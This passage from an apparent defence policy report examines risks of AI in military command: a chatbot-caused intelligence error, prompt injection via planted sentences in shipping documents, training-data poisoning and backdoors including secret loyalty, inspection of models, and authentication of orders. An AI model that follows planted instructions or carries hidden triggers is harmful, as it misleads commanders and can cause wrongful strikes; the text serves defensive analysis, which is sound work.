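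Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and two of CNN's sources said its aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

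The reported cause was error, and none of the accounts mentions a forged manifest, a planted document or any other deception. But CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was, and the military hasn't published the manifest or the chatbot's answer, so outsiders can't check the explanation.

An attacker could have exploited the same process. How easily depends on who selected the chatbot's material, and accounts differ. According to Israel National News, the chatbot combined classified signals intelligence with open sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both. If the chatbot searched public sources by itself, anyone who could publish a convincing page about the ship might have influenced the answer, whereas a forger would first have had to fool the analyst if the analyst chose the material. It is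 also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as the wrong answer. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. If the chatbot's answer had been pasted in unformatted, someone would probably have asked about the manifest much sooner.

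The check that worked came very late, and it may have happened only because boarding a Chinese ship is a serious step. If a report had wrongly said a ship was harmless, nobody would have had a reason to look again. One of CNN's sources said such errors had happened before in the intelligence community.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the parts it should follow. In prompt injection, the model follows text as an instruction when it should have treated that text only as information.

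For example, a headquarters might use an AI tool to summarise everything it holds on ships of interest. One shipping document contains a planted sentence asking any AI that reads it to leave out reports of unusual stops. The search retrieves the document because it mentions the right ship. The model follows the instruction, and the officer reads a summary in which the ship sailed straight from port to port. A forged manifest could only have misled the model about the cargo, whereas the planted sentence suppresses true reports from other sources. The omission is hard to notice because the officer would have to know what was missing.

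The danger grows when the AI is an agent with its own permissions. If the Transportation Command tool that reads State Department cables can only write text for a person, a planted instruction could at worst produce a bad summary. If the tool could also send messages or change a flight schedule, the instruction might make it do those things without any human deciding to.

Defenders can catch the attack at several points, starting with software that scans documents as they arrive. The German Marshall Fund's *When Robots Go Phishing* notes that AI can help to detect indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instructions arrive in a document. But planted instructions are rare among ordinary documents, so even a detector with a high success rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a headquarters' tools read 100,000 documents a day and ten contain planted instructions. A detector that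 catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent documents will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which nine or ten are real. Staff would soon stop reading the alarms, and the detector would still miss one planted document every two days on average.

A low rate of successful attacks can also mislead. If each planted document has a 1 percent chance of working, and an attacker gets 200 of them in front of the model, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, if the attempts are independent. (These figures are invented too.)

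Anyone buying a defence should ask how its maker tested it. A test against a fixed list of old attacks makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker will study it and try again. The buyer needs to know how many attempts the testers had, what the model was permitted to do, and how much ordinary work the defence disrupted. Disruption matters because operators in a war will soon switch off a tool that refuses a tenth of legitimate requests.

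A sturdier defence is to design the system so that it separates instructions from content. One model reads the untrusted document but has no tools, and can return only answers in a fixed form, such as a date or a port from an approved list. Ordinary software checks the form of each answer and passes it to a second part, which has permission to act but never receives the document. A planted instruction to cancel a flight therefore cannot reach the part that can cancel it. The document can still give a false port, so other checks are needed to catch false facts. The design also works poorly for jobs that need free text, such as summarising a cable for a general, because free text can carry the attacker's words.

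### Whether these weaknesses are new

Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that interference with data or models has far greater consequences once an alliance depends on them to see and decide. Kunertova draws on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, and concludes that people remain more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computing hardware.

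History mostly supports this. Decoys and forgeries are ancient, and even prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. For years, attackers could type a database command into a website's name field, and a badly written site would run it. In both attacks, a machine mistakenly treats someone else's content as an instruction.

Engineers fixed the database problem, however, by sending commands and data separately. An inspector can read the code and confirm that a name will never run as a command. Whether a language model treats a sentence as an instruction depends on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can yet read them the way an inspector reads code. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions and then test it, but the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled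 military systems* accepts that some of the attacks aren't unique to AI, but warns that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness may make others worse.

Kunertova seems right about how attackers get in and about most of the remedies, so a security team doesn't need to start from scratch. But the people who stress inspection are right that an authorising official can't approve a model's good behaviour on the same grounds as a database's. The sensible response is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction and to put the firm limits in ordinary code around it, where inspectors can read them.

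### When an attack looks like a fault

If investigators had found something odd in the Chinese ship's documents, they would have had to work out whether China, Iran or somebody else had put it there, or whether the shipping company had made a mistake. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which the European arm of the research institute RAND wrote for the British Foreign Office and published on 29 September 2026, examines how such doubt could affect relations between states. Its researchers worked through five scenarios of attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure. These can show how a crisis might develop, but not how often attacks succeed or how likely any of the five scenarios is.

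RAND found that the mere perception that Britain's AI is vulnerable could undermine the credibility of its defence with allies and adversaries. An enemy might therefore gain from a failed attack, or from falsely claiming a successful one.

Attacks are hard to attribute because a strange output from an AI model may be an ordinary malfunction. The spread of attack tools to groups other than states also increases the number of possible attackers. The Atlantic Council's report independently reaches a similar view, that complexity makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. A government that blames an enemy for its own model's error may retaliate without cause, while mistaking an attack for a malfunction leaves the enemy free to continue.

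The study's most worrying finding on escalation is that some of the equipment that carries ordinary military orders also serves nuclear forces. An attack meant to disrupt only ordinary orders may therefore disrupt nuclear ones too, and the country attacked could take this for preparation for a nuclear strike.

RAND also thinks that attackers may have an advantage over defenders when the target is AI. Zhang and colleagues' findings about hidden objects make this harder to accept as a general rule, though both could be true if text is much easier to attack than cameras. RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, fallback systems, and lines of communication with adversaries so that a government can ask before it retaliates.

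The system should keep the exact documents and images the model received, along with the model's version and settings, because reviewers can't reconstruct why the model reached a conclusion from a log of the conclusion alone. With these records, they can rerun the case, removing one document at a time to see when the answer changes. If removing a single web page changes the answer from "nuclear components" to "machine parts", they should find out who wrote the page.

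### Why two reports may count as one

Officers usually want a second source before they act on a surprising claim. How well this protects them depends on whether the second source got the information independently.

Suppose that before any report arrives, an analyst gives a ship a 1 percent chance of carrying nuclear components. A certain kind of source reports such a cargo 90 percent of the time when it is there and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. One report multiplies the odds that the cargo is there by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, raising them from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15 percent. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 18 again. But if the second source copied the first, it would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so its report leaves the odds unchanged.

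| What the analyst has | Probability that the cargo is nuclear |
|---|---|
| No report | 1% |
| One report | 15% |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 15% |
| Two reports, with an even chance that the second is a copy | 25% |
| Two independent reports | 77% |

An analyst who mistakes a copy for an independent source will believe the claim is probably true when it is probably false. As the fourth row shows, even suspecting that the second report is a copy removes most of its value, because a false claim is far more likely to be repeated through copying than through a second independent mistake.

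The press coverage of the ship is a good example. Israel National News, The Indian Express, The Maritime Executive and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) all repeat CNN's story, so they don't confirm it. Retelling can also add details. Homeland Security News Wire says the supposed components were going to Iran, while the Straits Times article, from the news agency AFP, says CNN didn't specify where the ship was bound. An AI tool that counted articles would find at least five sources for the story, although it comes from one news organisation citing four anonymous sources.

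Each item should carry a record of who collected it, when, from what source, and which people or programs have changed it since. The system can then warn the analyst if two reports trace back to the same source. To preserve this record in AI summaries, each sentence should link to the item it is based on. Somebody still has to check some of the linked items, because a model can cite a document that doesn't support its sentence.

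Good information is useless if it stays in the wrong database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators of the strike on the Iranian school found the main failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and military systems that didn't share data. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) adds that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target from outdated information. A record of origin attached to the building's entry would have shown the person approving the strike the date of the old data and, ideally, the analyst's note.

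### Reviewers who can disagree

A display should also show how uncertain its contents are. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. An officer can question "possible launcher, one camera, image four days old" much more easily than "launcher". Percentages are useful only if someone has tested them. About 80 percent of the objects a model labels as 80 percent certain should turn out to be correctly identified, and staff can check this against later evidence. Enemy decoys will make the old percentages too high, so staff have to keep checking during the war.

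Human reviewers are the last safeguard, but probably a weaker one than officials tend to suggest. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Intelligence officials told CNN that AI also puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express.

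An overseer can measure the time spent on checks. The 2,000 targets claimed for the first 96 hours in Iran average about one every three minutes. If a proper check takes half an hour, ten or eleven people would have to be checking at every moment, with others to relieve them. No one has said publicly how many checkers there were.

Commanders can also ask reviewers to write down their judgement of an image before seeing the model's label, which prevents simple copying. Exercise staff can add known false items to the stream and count how many the reviewers reject. Reviewers who reject nothing in a month of real work probably aren't checking the items. Reviewers also need to know that disagreement won't damage their careers. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a companion to the study of attacks on AI, concludes that staff must keep the skills to challenge machine outputs, which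 will get harder as machines do more of the work from which people used to learn.

Checking takes time, and a real launcher may drive away in the meantime. Commanders can reasonably accept a quick check for a lone vehicle in an empty desert but insist on a slow one for a building in a town or a ship under a foreign flag.

### Influence without command

A person who corrupts the AI's inputs usually gains influence over decisions but not command of forces, so in the terms used earlier, this is deception rather than capture. If someone had planted the false information about the Chinese ship, the boarding teams would still have answered to their own commanders. The forger couldn't have sent them to a different ship the next morning or stopped officials from calling off the operation.

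Influence can still be enough for some purposes. A state that wanted two rivals to fight each other would need to cause only one bad decision at the right moment. A coup also needs troops, so false inputs could help plotters mainly by confusing everyone else.

The distinction depends on a human making a decision between the input and the action. An agent that can issue instructions removes that decision, as does a weapon that picks its own targets. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Nothing suggests that anyone had deceived that drone. But anyone who can deceive such a weapon's sensors can affect where it strikes without persuading an officer, although they control only what its sensors detect and can't give it a new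 mission.

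## Checking the model for planted behaviour

Protecting a model's inputs does little good if someone has already altered the model. Inspectors can't read a model's weights (the numbers set in training) the way they read ordinary code, so an army that buys a model has to judge it partly by its behaviour and partly by the records of how the developer made it.

### From public text to a classified network

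Suppose an army wants a model that drafts plans on a secret network. The developer first pre-trains the model to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet. At this stage, an attacker can corrupt the training data, which is called data poisoning, without breaking in, because anyone can publish a web page. But an outsider can't tell whether the developer's filters will remove the page, or whether it will have the intended effect if they don't. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this a "spray and pray" operation in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI models.

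They do report one success. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. Their source is an account the researcher co-wrote.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Most of these examples are private, so usually only an employee or contractor can poison them. An insider also has a better chance of success than an outsider because they can see what the filters look for. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully, since they expect attacks to come from the internet. After training, anyone who can replace the file of weights could swap in a different model.

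More people handle the model during delivery. One company may write its standing instructions and connect it to other software, and administrators then install the model on the classified network. In 2026 US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency set up a joint task force to assess how commercial models could run safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Finally, the army may fine-tune the model again on its own documents.

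| Stage | Who could alter the model | What the buyer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anyone whose published text the developer collects; staff who select or filter it | Sources and dates; a log of every filter |
| Fine-tuning | Employees and data contractors; sometimes users, if their ratings feed into training | The full set of examples, and who supplied each part |
| Storage and release | Anyone who can replace the weights; executives who can override the controls | A signed fingerprint of the approved version; the names of those who approved it |
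| Integration | The company that writes the standing instructions and connects the tools | The instructions, the list of tools, and a history of changes |
| Classified network | Administrators; staff who fine-tune on military data | A fingerprint of the running model; a log of any further training |

Executives deserve particular attention because they can often override security rules and present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers are also a risk because they work directly on the training data and weights and attract less notice.

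### Four kinds of tampering

The simplest kind of tampering makes the model slower or less capable. Ordinary performance tests should reveal this, and Banerjee and Aarne think few attackers would bother with it at present.

Systematic bias makes a model consistently favour one side. Researchers have demonstrated it in small models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of a very small model's training text, which raised its preference for the favoured answer by about 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning cut the increase to about seven points. In the study's larger models, less than 15 percent of the effect remained after fine-tuning.

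Banerjee and Aarne think bias is relatively easy to detect, because it appears whenever a tester asks about the subject. That seems right for political slogans but too optimistic for military estimates. If a model understates an enemy's missile stocks by a tenth, testers will notice only if they have a good independent estimate of those stocks.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A hypothetical drone, for example, might work normally until its camera picks up a certain marking, and then fail to engage. Researchers have planted backdoors in many models.

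The most sophisticated kind of secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model works out for itself what would help the person or group it covertly serves. Banerjee and Aarne argue that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for someone in this way, but may acquire them soon. Their view on agency may already be out of date, since the AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 showed a considerable amount of it. But secretly serving one person for years, across many situations, is much harder than what those agents did.

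In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights to favour one politician in a limited set of conversations. The behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations meant to produce it, and hardly ever in similar ones that were not. It was less reliable in other settings. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the kind of loyalty that a coup would require.

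### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the best-known evidence on how little poisoned text it takes to plant a behaviour in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model only produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared.

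At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data. In earlier studies, researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

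Banerjee and Aarne think the result suggests that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. But Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the experiment, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

This caution is reasonable because producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is about the simplest thing a model could learn. A planning model loyal to a particular general would have to recognise the general's interests in situations its training never covered, and favour them without looking odd. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning developers normally do before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data according to a complex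 plan, which is a less ambitious aim than planting loyalty.

In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was a fixed harmful command. The agents never produced it in five tests with 250 poisoned documents, each a single training run.

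A much larger dose of poison, 0.1 percent of the training data (roughly half a million documents, judging by the counts for smaller doses), created a backdoor that survived all the later training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent produced the command in about 51 percent of individual tries, and at least once in 32 tries for about 93 percent of the requests. It almost never produced the command without a trigger, and it scored about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

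So the figure of 250 doesn't apply even to a fairly simple action. But at the larger dose, bigger models were more vulnerable. The 93 percent figure was for the largest model, compared with 52 percent for the middle size and 13 percent for the smallest. Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable, though they are extrapolating from three small sizes. In the bias experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. Both results could be right, perhaps because fine-tuning covers many ordinary questions and answers but would almost never include the trigger.

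More complex behaviour also seems harder to plant. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a simple backdoor took fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the narrow loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations. These were fine-tuning examples, so an attacker would probably need someone inside the company to insert them. A large set of strange conversations is also easier to notice than 250 web pages among billions.

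### What to require before accepting a model

The army's acceptance procedure should begin with the training data records, before anyone queries the model. The developer should document where and when it collected each part of the public text. It should also document which model wrote any AI-generated text, because a compromised model can pass planted behaviour on to models trained on that text.

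Inspectors can't read all the pre-training data, but they can sample it and examine the fine-tuning examples much more closely. AI can help with this. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate random samples of their training data for suspicious content. When about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated samples came from the poisoned part. Three samples are very few, but one genuine find is enough to start an investigation.

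Inspectors can also add a few known bad documents and check whether the filters catch them. But Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker could defeat even a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text if such text made up about 0.0003 percent of a very large model's training data. Their calculation assumes that the gibberish result holds for a model several hundred times larger than any in the experiment, so it is a weak forecast, but still a good reason not to rely on filtering alone.

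The developer should also protect the training data, the filters and the weights with the same separation of duties and tamper-evident logs as other software, including for executives. Dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams can make an insider attack harder, but it slows the work and means that very few people understand the whole system.

The developer then signs a fingerprint of the exact weights it tested. The army should recalculate the fingerprint on the classified network before first use and at intervals while the model is running. This would reveal a swapped file. It would also reveal a well-meant change, such as compressing the model to run on smaller computers, after which the army should test the model again. As with other software, a valid signature doesn't rule out tampering before the developer signed.

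### What 10,000 clean trials show

Behavioural tests come next. Suppose the army gives the model 10,000 planning tasks that are representative of real work, and it makes no dangerous errors. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0003. The army can therefore put a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.03 percent on the failure rate under those conditions. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If staff gave the model 100,000 similar tasks a day, the result would still be compatible with about 30 dangerous errors a day.

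The bound does not cover a trigger that was absent from the trials. Suppose a certain code name makes the model leave one brigade out of every plan, and none of the 10,000 tasks includes that name. The backdoored model will do exactly as well as a clean one. An official who put the chance of such a backdoor at 1 percent before the trials should not change that estimate afterwards, because both models were equally likely to pass.

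More trials help only if they are likely to include the trigger. If the trigger appeared by chance in one task out of 100,000, a test set of 10,000 tasks would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A sensible attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Testers are more likely to find planted behaviour if they use real names, map formats and message styles from the network where the model will run. They should also repeat each task. With the less effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the largest agent produced the planted command in fewer than 2 percent of tries, but at least once in 32 tries for about 10 percent of the requests. A tester who tried each request once would have missed most of these. However, running 100 tasks 100 times each doesn't give 10,000 independent trials, so the simple bound doesn't apply.

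### Looking inside the model

Auditors limited to querying a model have often missed planted objectives. The contract should therefore give inspectors access to the weights. (Who should employ these inspectors is a separate question.)

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on this problem in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast and works best on small models when inspectors have other models to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the unwanted behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the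 programme's tests, but it needs far more computing power.

Neither method is adequate for large language models, which the report calls an unsolved security challenge because they accept so many possible inputs. Inspection is therefore weakest for the planning model in this example. It is probably more useful for the smaller vision models that label objects in drone video, but methods that work on images often fail on text.

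Finding a trigger in a model doesn't prove that someone planted it. Models can develop something like a backdoor by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An army should reject the model either way, because an enemy could exploit an accidental trigger too, but it shouldn't accuse the supplier of sabotage on that evidence alone.

An army could test its inspectors by having a separate team plant harmless backdoors in some copies of a model and leave others clean. The results would show how often inspectors find the kinds of backdoor that the team thought to plant. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a related exercise, in which the government would organise security companies to try to poison leading models.

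Since no inspection can rule out a backdoor, the army should also limit what the model can do. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring a model's actions and confining it to an isolated environment, as do Hu and colleagues. As with prompt injection, limited permissions can stop a planted command, but they work less well against a biased plan, which looks like ordinary output. A second model from another supplier might reveal the bias if it doesn't share the same flaw.

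### After every update

Test results apply only to the version tested. Any change to the weights, standing instructions or tools requires retesting. Even if the weights stay the same, new instructions could contain a trigger.

Repeating the whole procedure for each weekly update would probably take too long. The army could instead run the old and new versions on the same tasks, have people read the cases where the answers differ, and reserve the full procedure for new weights. The risk is that many small updates may each look harmless but add up to a harmful change. The army should therefore also compare the latest version with the last one it tested fully.

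If inspectors find a backdoor, the army should withdraw the model. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while preserving the model's normal performance. If an attacker swapped the model file, the army can easily replace it, but if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, every later version of the model is suspect, as is any other model trained on its output.

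### Training on classified data

Fine-tuning on classified documents could make the planning model much more useful. It also has a security advantage, because outsiders can't add to a private collection by publishing a web page and would normally need an insider. But intelligence files contain intercepted messages and captured documents that enemies wrote, and an enemy who expected an army to train a model on these files could plant false material in its own messages and documents.

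Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check the data. The engineers who know the model best may not have clearance, and cleared officers may not recognise poisoned data. If the files come from several restricted programmes, perhaps nobody is allowed to read the whole set. Any AI tool that helps with the search has to run on the classified network and needs its own acceptance test there.

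Secrecy also makes testing harder. A trigger could be a classified code name, which tests on an unclassified network would never include. If the model fails on a secret document, the army may be unable to send that document to the supplier for diagnosis. The army could limit this problem by having many outside experts test the model before it receives any secret data. Cleared staff could then concentrate on what changed afterwards.

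The finished model could also repeat a secret from its training data to a user who has no right to see the original file, or infer a secret from several less sensitive facts. Unlike a database, a model has no separate record of each secret for an administrator to lock. It is safest to assume that anyone who can use the model can learn anything in its training data, so the army would need a separate model for each level of access.

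A simpler option is to keep the documents in a database and let the model retrieve only those the current user is allowed to read. The army can then correct or delete a document without retraining the model. But this leaves the model exposed to prompt injection.

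## Making sure that an order is genuine

Even when a planning model passes every test, someone has to turn its plan into orders. These travel over networks that an enemy may be able to reach, and the receiving unit has to decide whether to obey them. A tank crew can call headquarters about a strange order, but an uncrewed vehicle has to rely on checks that engineers built into it. These checks are the core of what Torges calls integrity of command.

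### Four checks on one order

In the earlier example of an army with 1,000 vehicles, a battalion commander orders ten of them at 06:00 to guard a bridge until noon. The order names the vehicles, the commander and the hours it covers, and has the serial number 418.

The commander's device then signs the order. A chip inside the device holds a secret number, the private key, and each vehicle holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't make them:

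*signature = Sign(private key, order)*

*Verify(public key, order, signature) = valid or invalid*

The signature depends on every character of the order. If somebody on the network changes "bridge" to "village", the signature no longer matches and the vehicle rejects the order.

A valid signature shows only that someone used the commander's key. The vehicle therefore also checks an authority record, signed by a higher headquarters, that lists what the holder of that key may do. The record might allow the commander to move the battalion's 100 vehicles within one district until midnight. Next, the vehicle uses its own clock to confirm that the order is in effect. Last, it compares the order's serial number with those it has already accepted. It has accepted 417, so 418 is new, but it will reject a second copy of 418. Without this check, an enemy could record a genuine order to leave the bridge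 and send it again later.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A forged order, or one that somebody altered on the way | An order signed with a stolen key, or by a commander whom someone has deceived |
| Current authority | A dismissed commander, or one who tries to direct another battalion's vehicles | A dismissal the vehicle hasn't heard about; a false entry in the record |
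| Time limit | An old order that arrives late | Anything sent within the limit; everything, if someone can change the vehicle's clock |
| Serial number | A second copy of an order | The first copy of an order that an enemy held back for an hour |

### A stolen key, a dismissed commander and a lost link

Suppose a thief steals the commander's device at 07:00 and can unlock it. The thief sends order 419, telling the vehicles to leave the bridge. The vehicles leave because the signature is valid, the commander still has authority, the hours are right and the order number is new.

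The authority record limits the damage, because the thief can't move more than one battalion's vehicles or send them outside the district. The serial number may also expose the theft. When the real commander sends an order numbered 419 from a spare device, the vehicles will reject it as a repeat, and that rejection should set off an alarm at headquarters. Headquarters can then withdraw the stolen key. For dangerous orders, the vehicles could also require a second officer's signature, so that one stolen device isn't enough to issue them.

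Suppose instead that nobody steals anything, but headquarters dismisses the commander at 08:00. The commander's key still makes valid signatures, so headquarters has to send every vehicle a new authority record to make it reject further orders from the commander. Headquarters also has to decide what happens to order 418, which was genuine when the commander gave it. If the commander was dismissed for poor performance, the vehicles should probably go on guarding the bridge, but if the commander was plotting a coup, headquarters will want to cancel all of the commander's recent orders. The system therefore needs to let headquarters either keep or cancel orders given before the dismissal.

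The key that signs authority records is more useful to a coup plotter than any commander's key, because whoever holds it can appoint disloyal commanders as well as dismiss loyal ones. A new record should therefore need signatures from several offices, just as cancelling many accounts at once should.

In the third case, jamming cuts the radio link at 07:30, half an hour before the dismissal, so the vehicles never receive the new record. If the dismissed commander drives to the bridge with a short-range radio, the vehicles will accept the commander's orders until the old record expires at midnight. A shorter expiry would help but, as with tablet credentials, would lock out loyal users sooner.

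Order 418 expires at noon, and the vehicles have no new one. They could stop, return to base, or stay and defend themselves. Stopping is safest near civilians, but it would let an enemy disable the whole force by jamming its communications. The vehicles also can't distinguish jamming from headquarters having no new orders to send. A short signed message every few minutes, confirming that nothing has changed, would at least let them do that.

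### Codes and locks for nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have used such checks for much longer. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this policy to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The president carries a card of identification codes, known as the "biscuit". According to Brookings (2020), the president uses these codes to prove his or her identity when sending an order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and the defence secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president. Strategic Command then passes it on in a coded message that missile, submarine and bomber crews can authenticate.

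Bill Clinton reportedly lost the card holding his authentication codes for months, and after a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the FBI recovered Reagan's card from a hospital trash can, as Knight-Boyle recounts. Anyone who found a president's card would still have had to convince the officials who verify the order. The more likely danger was that the real president couldn't prove his identity quickly.

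Authentication codes protect crews from false orders, but they don't stop people with physical control of a weapon from using it without an order. To prevent that, engineers developed permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon unusable until somebody enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for US nuclear weapons in Europe. The first ones were little more than locks on the controls. Later versions encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, and some disable the weapon if anyone tampers with it.

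A lock can also stop a genuine order from being carried out if the code does not arrive in time. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that the US Air Force worried so much about this that it set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have made the locks almost useless. The Air Force has denied this.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate otherwise. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime, or one in a million in a crash or fire. Part of the protection against such accidents is a switch that opens only for a unique pattern of electrical pulses, which a human must enter and which the weapon can't store.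 This switch protects against hazards such as lightning and faulty wiring, while the permissive action link is designed to prevent unauthorised use.

The "always" requirement, that crews will carry out a valid order, can also be measured. The Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a Strategic Command instruction that defines this measure as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. Nobody can put a comparable number on unauthorised use, because a plotter, unlike a natural hazard such as lightning, adapts to the safeguards.

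Keeping nuclear forces ready to act conflicts with preventing their unintended use. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely. Delegating this authority improves readiness, because an enemy can't disable the whole force by killing a few leaders, but it also gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war.

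Some designs do better than others on both counts. Suppose that headquarters can reach each keyholder 95 percent of the time, and that there is a 1 percent chance that an enemy controls any given key. If these chances are independent (and they are invented), the results are:

| Signatures required | A genuine order gets through | An enemy can give an order |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 95% | 1% |
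| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3% |
| Both of two | 90.3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring signatures from any two of three officers is more reliable and more secure than relying on one officer. If each officer can be reached 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two can be reached 99.3 percent of the time (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05). The advantage shrinks if one jammer can cut off all three officers, or if one help desk can reset all their keys.

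### Gorbachev's briefcase

The Soviet system faced a real test in August 1991, when plotters detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house at Foros in Crimea. Singh used the coup to show how plotters lose when their troops stop believing in them. It also shows that a stolen command device may be of little use.

Gorbachev's briefcase, code-named Cheget, travelled everywhere with him. It was a communications device that connected him to the rocket forces' underground command centre near Moscow (The World, 2016), although people called it the nuclear button. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) gives the fullest account of what happened to it, translating testimony that the plotters' prosecutors published.

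Three officers were on duty with the briefcase, in a guesthouse about 100 metres from Gorbachev's. At 16:32 on 18 August, their lines to Moscow and to the president stopped working. They still had a radio telephone to a local exchange, where staff told them there had been "a breakdown" and stopped answering soon after 17:00. General Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the officer in charge that the lines were supposed to be off, that they would stay off for 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew about it.

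The next morning, a duty officer in Moscow reported that a rock slide had cut the cable near Foros. Colonel Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's nuclear link, had just heard about the coup on the radio and doubted the explanation. The General Staff then ordered the officers and their equipment back to Moscow. The officers erased the terminal's memory and flew back that evening in the president's plane.

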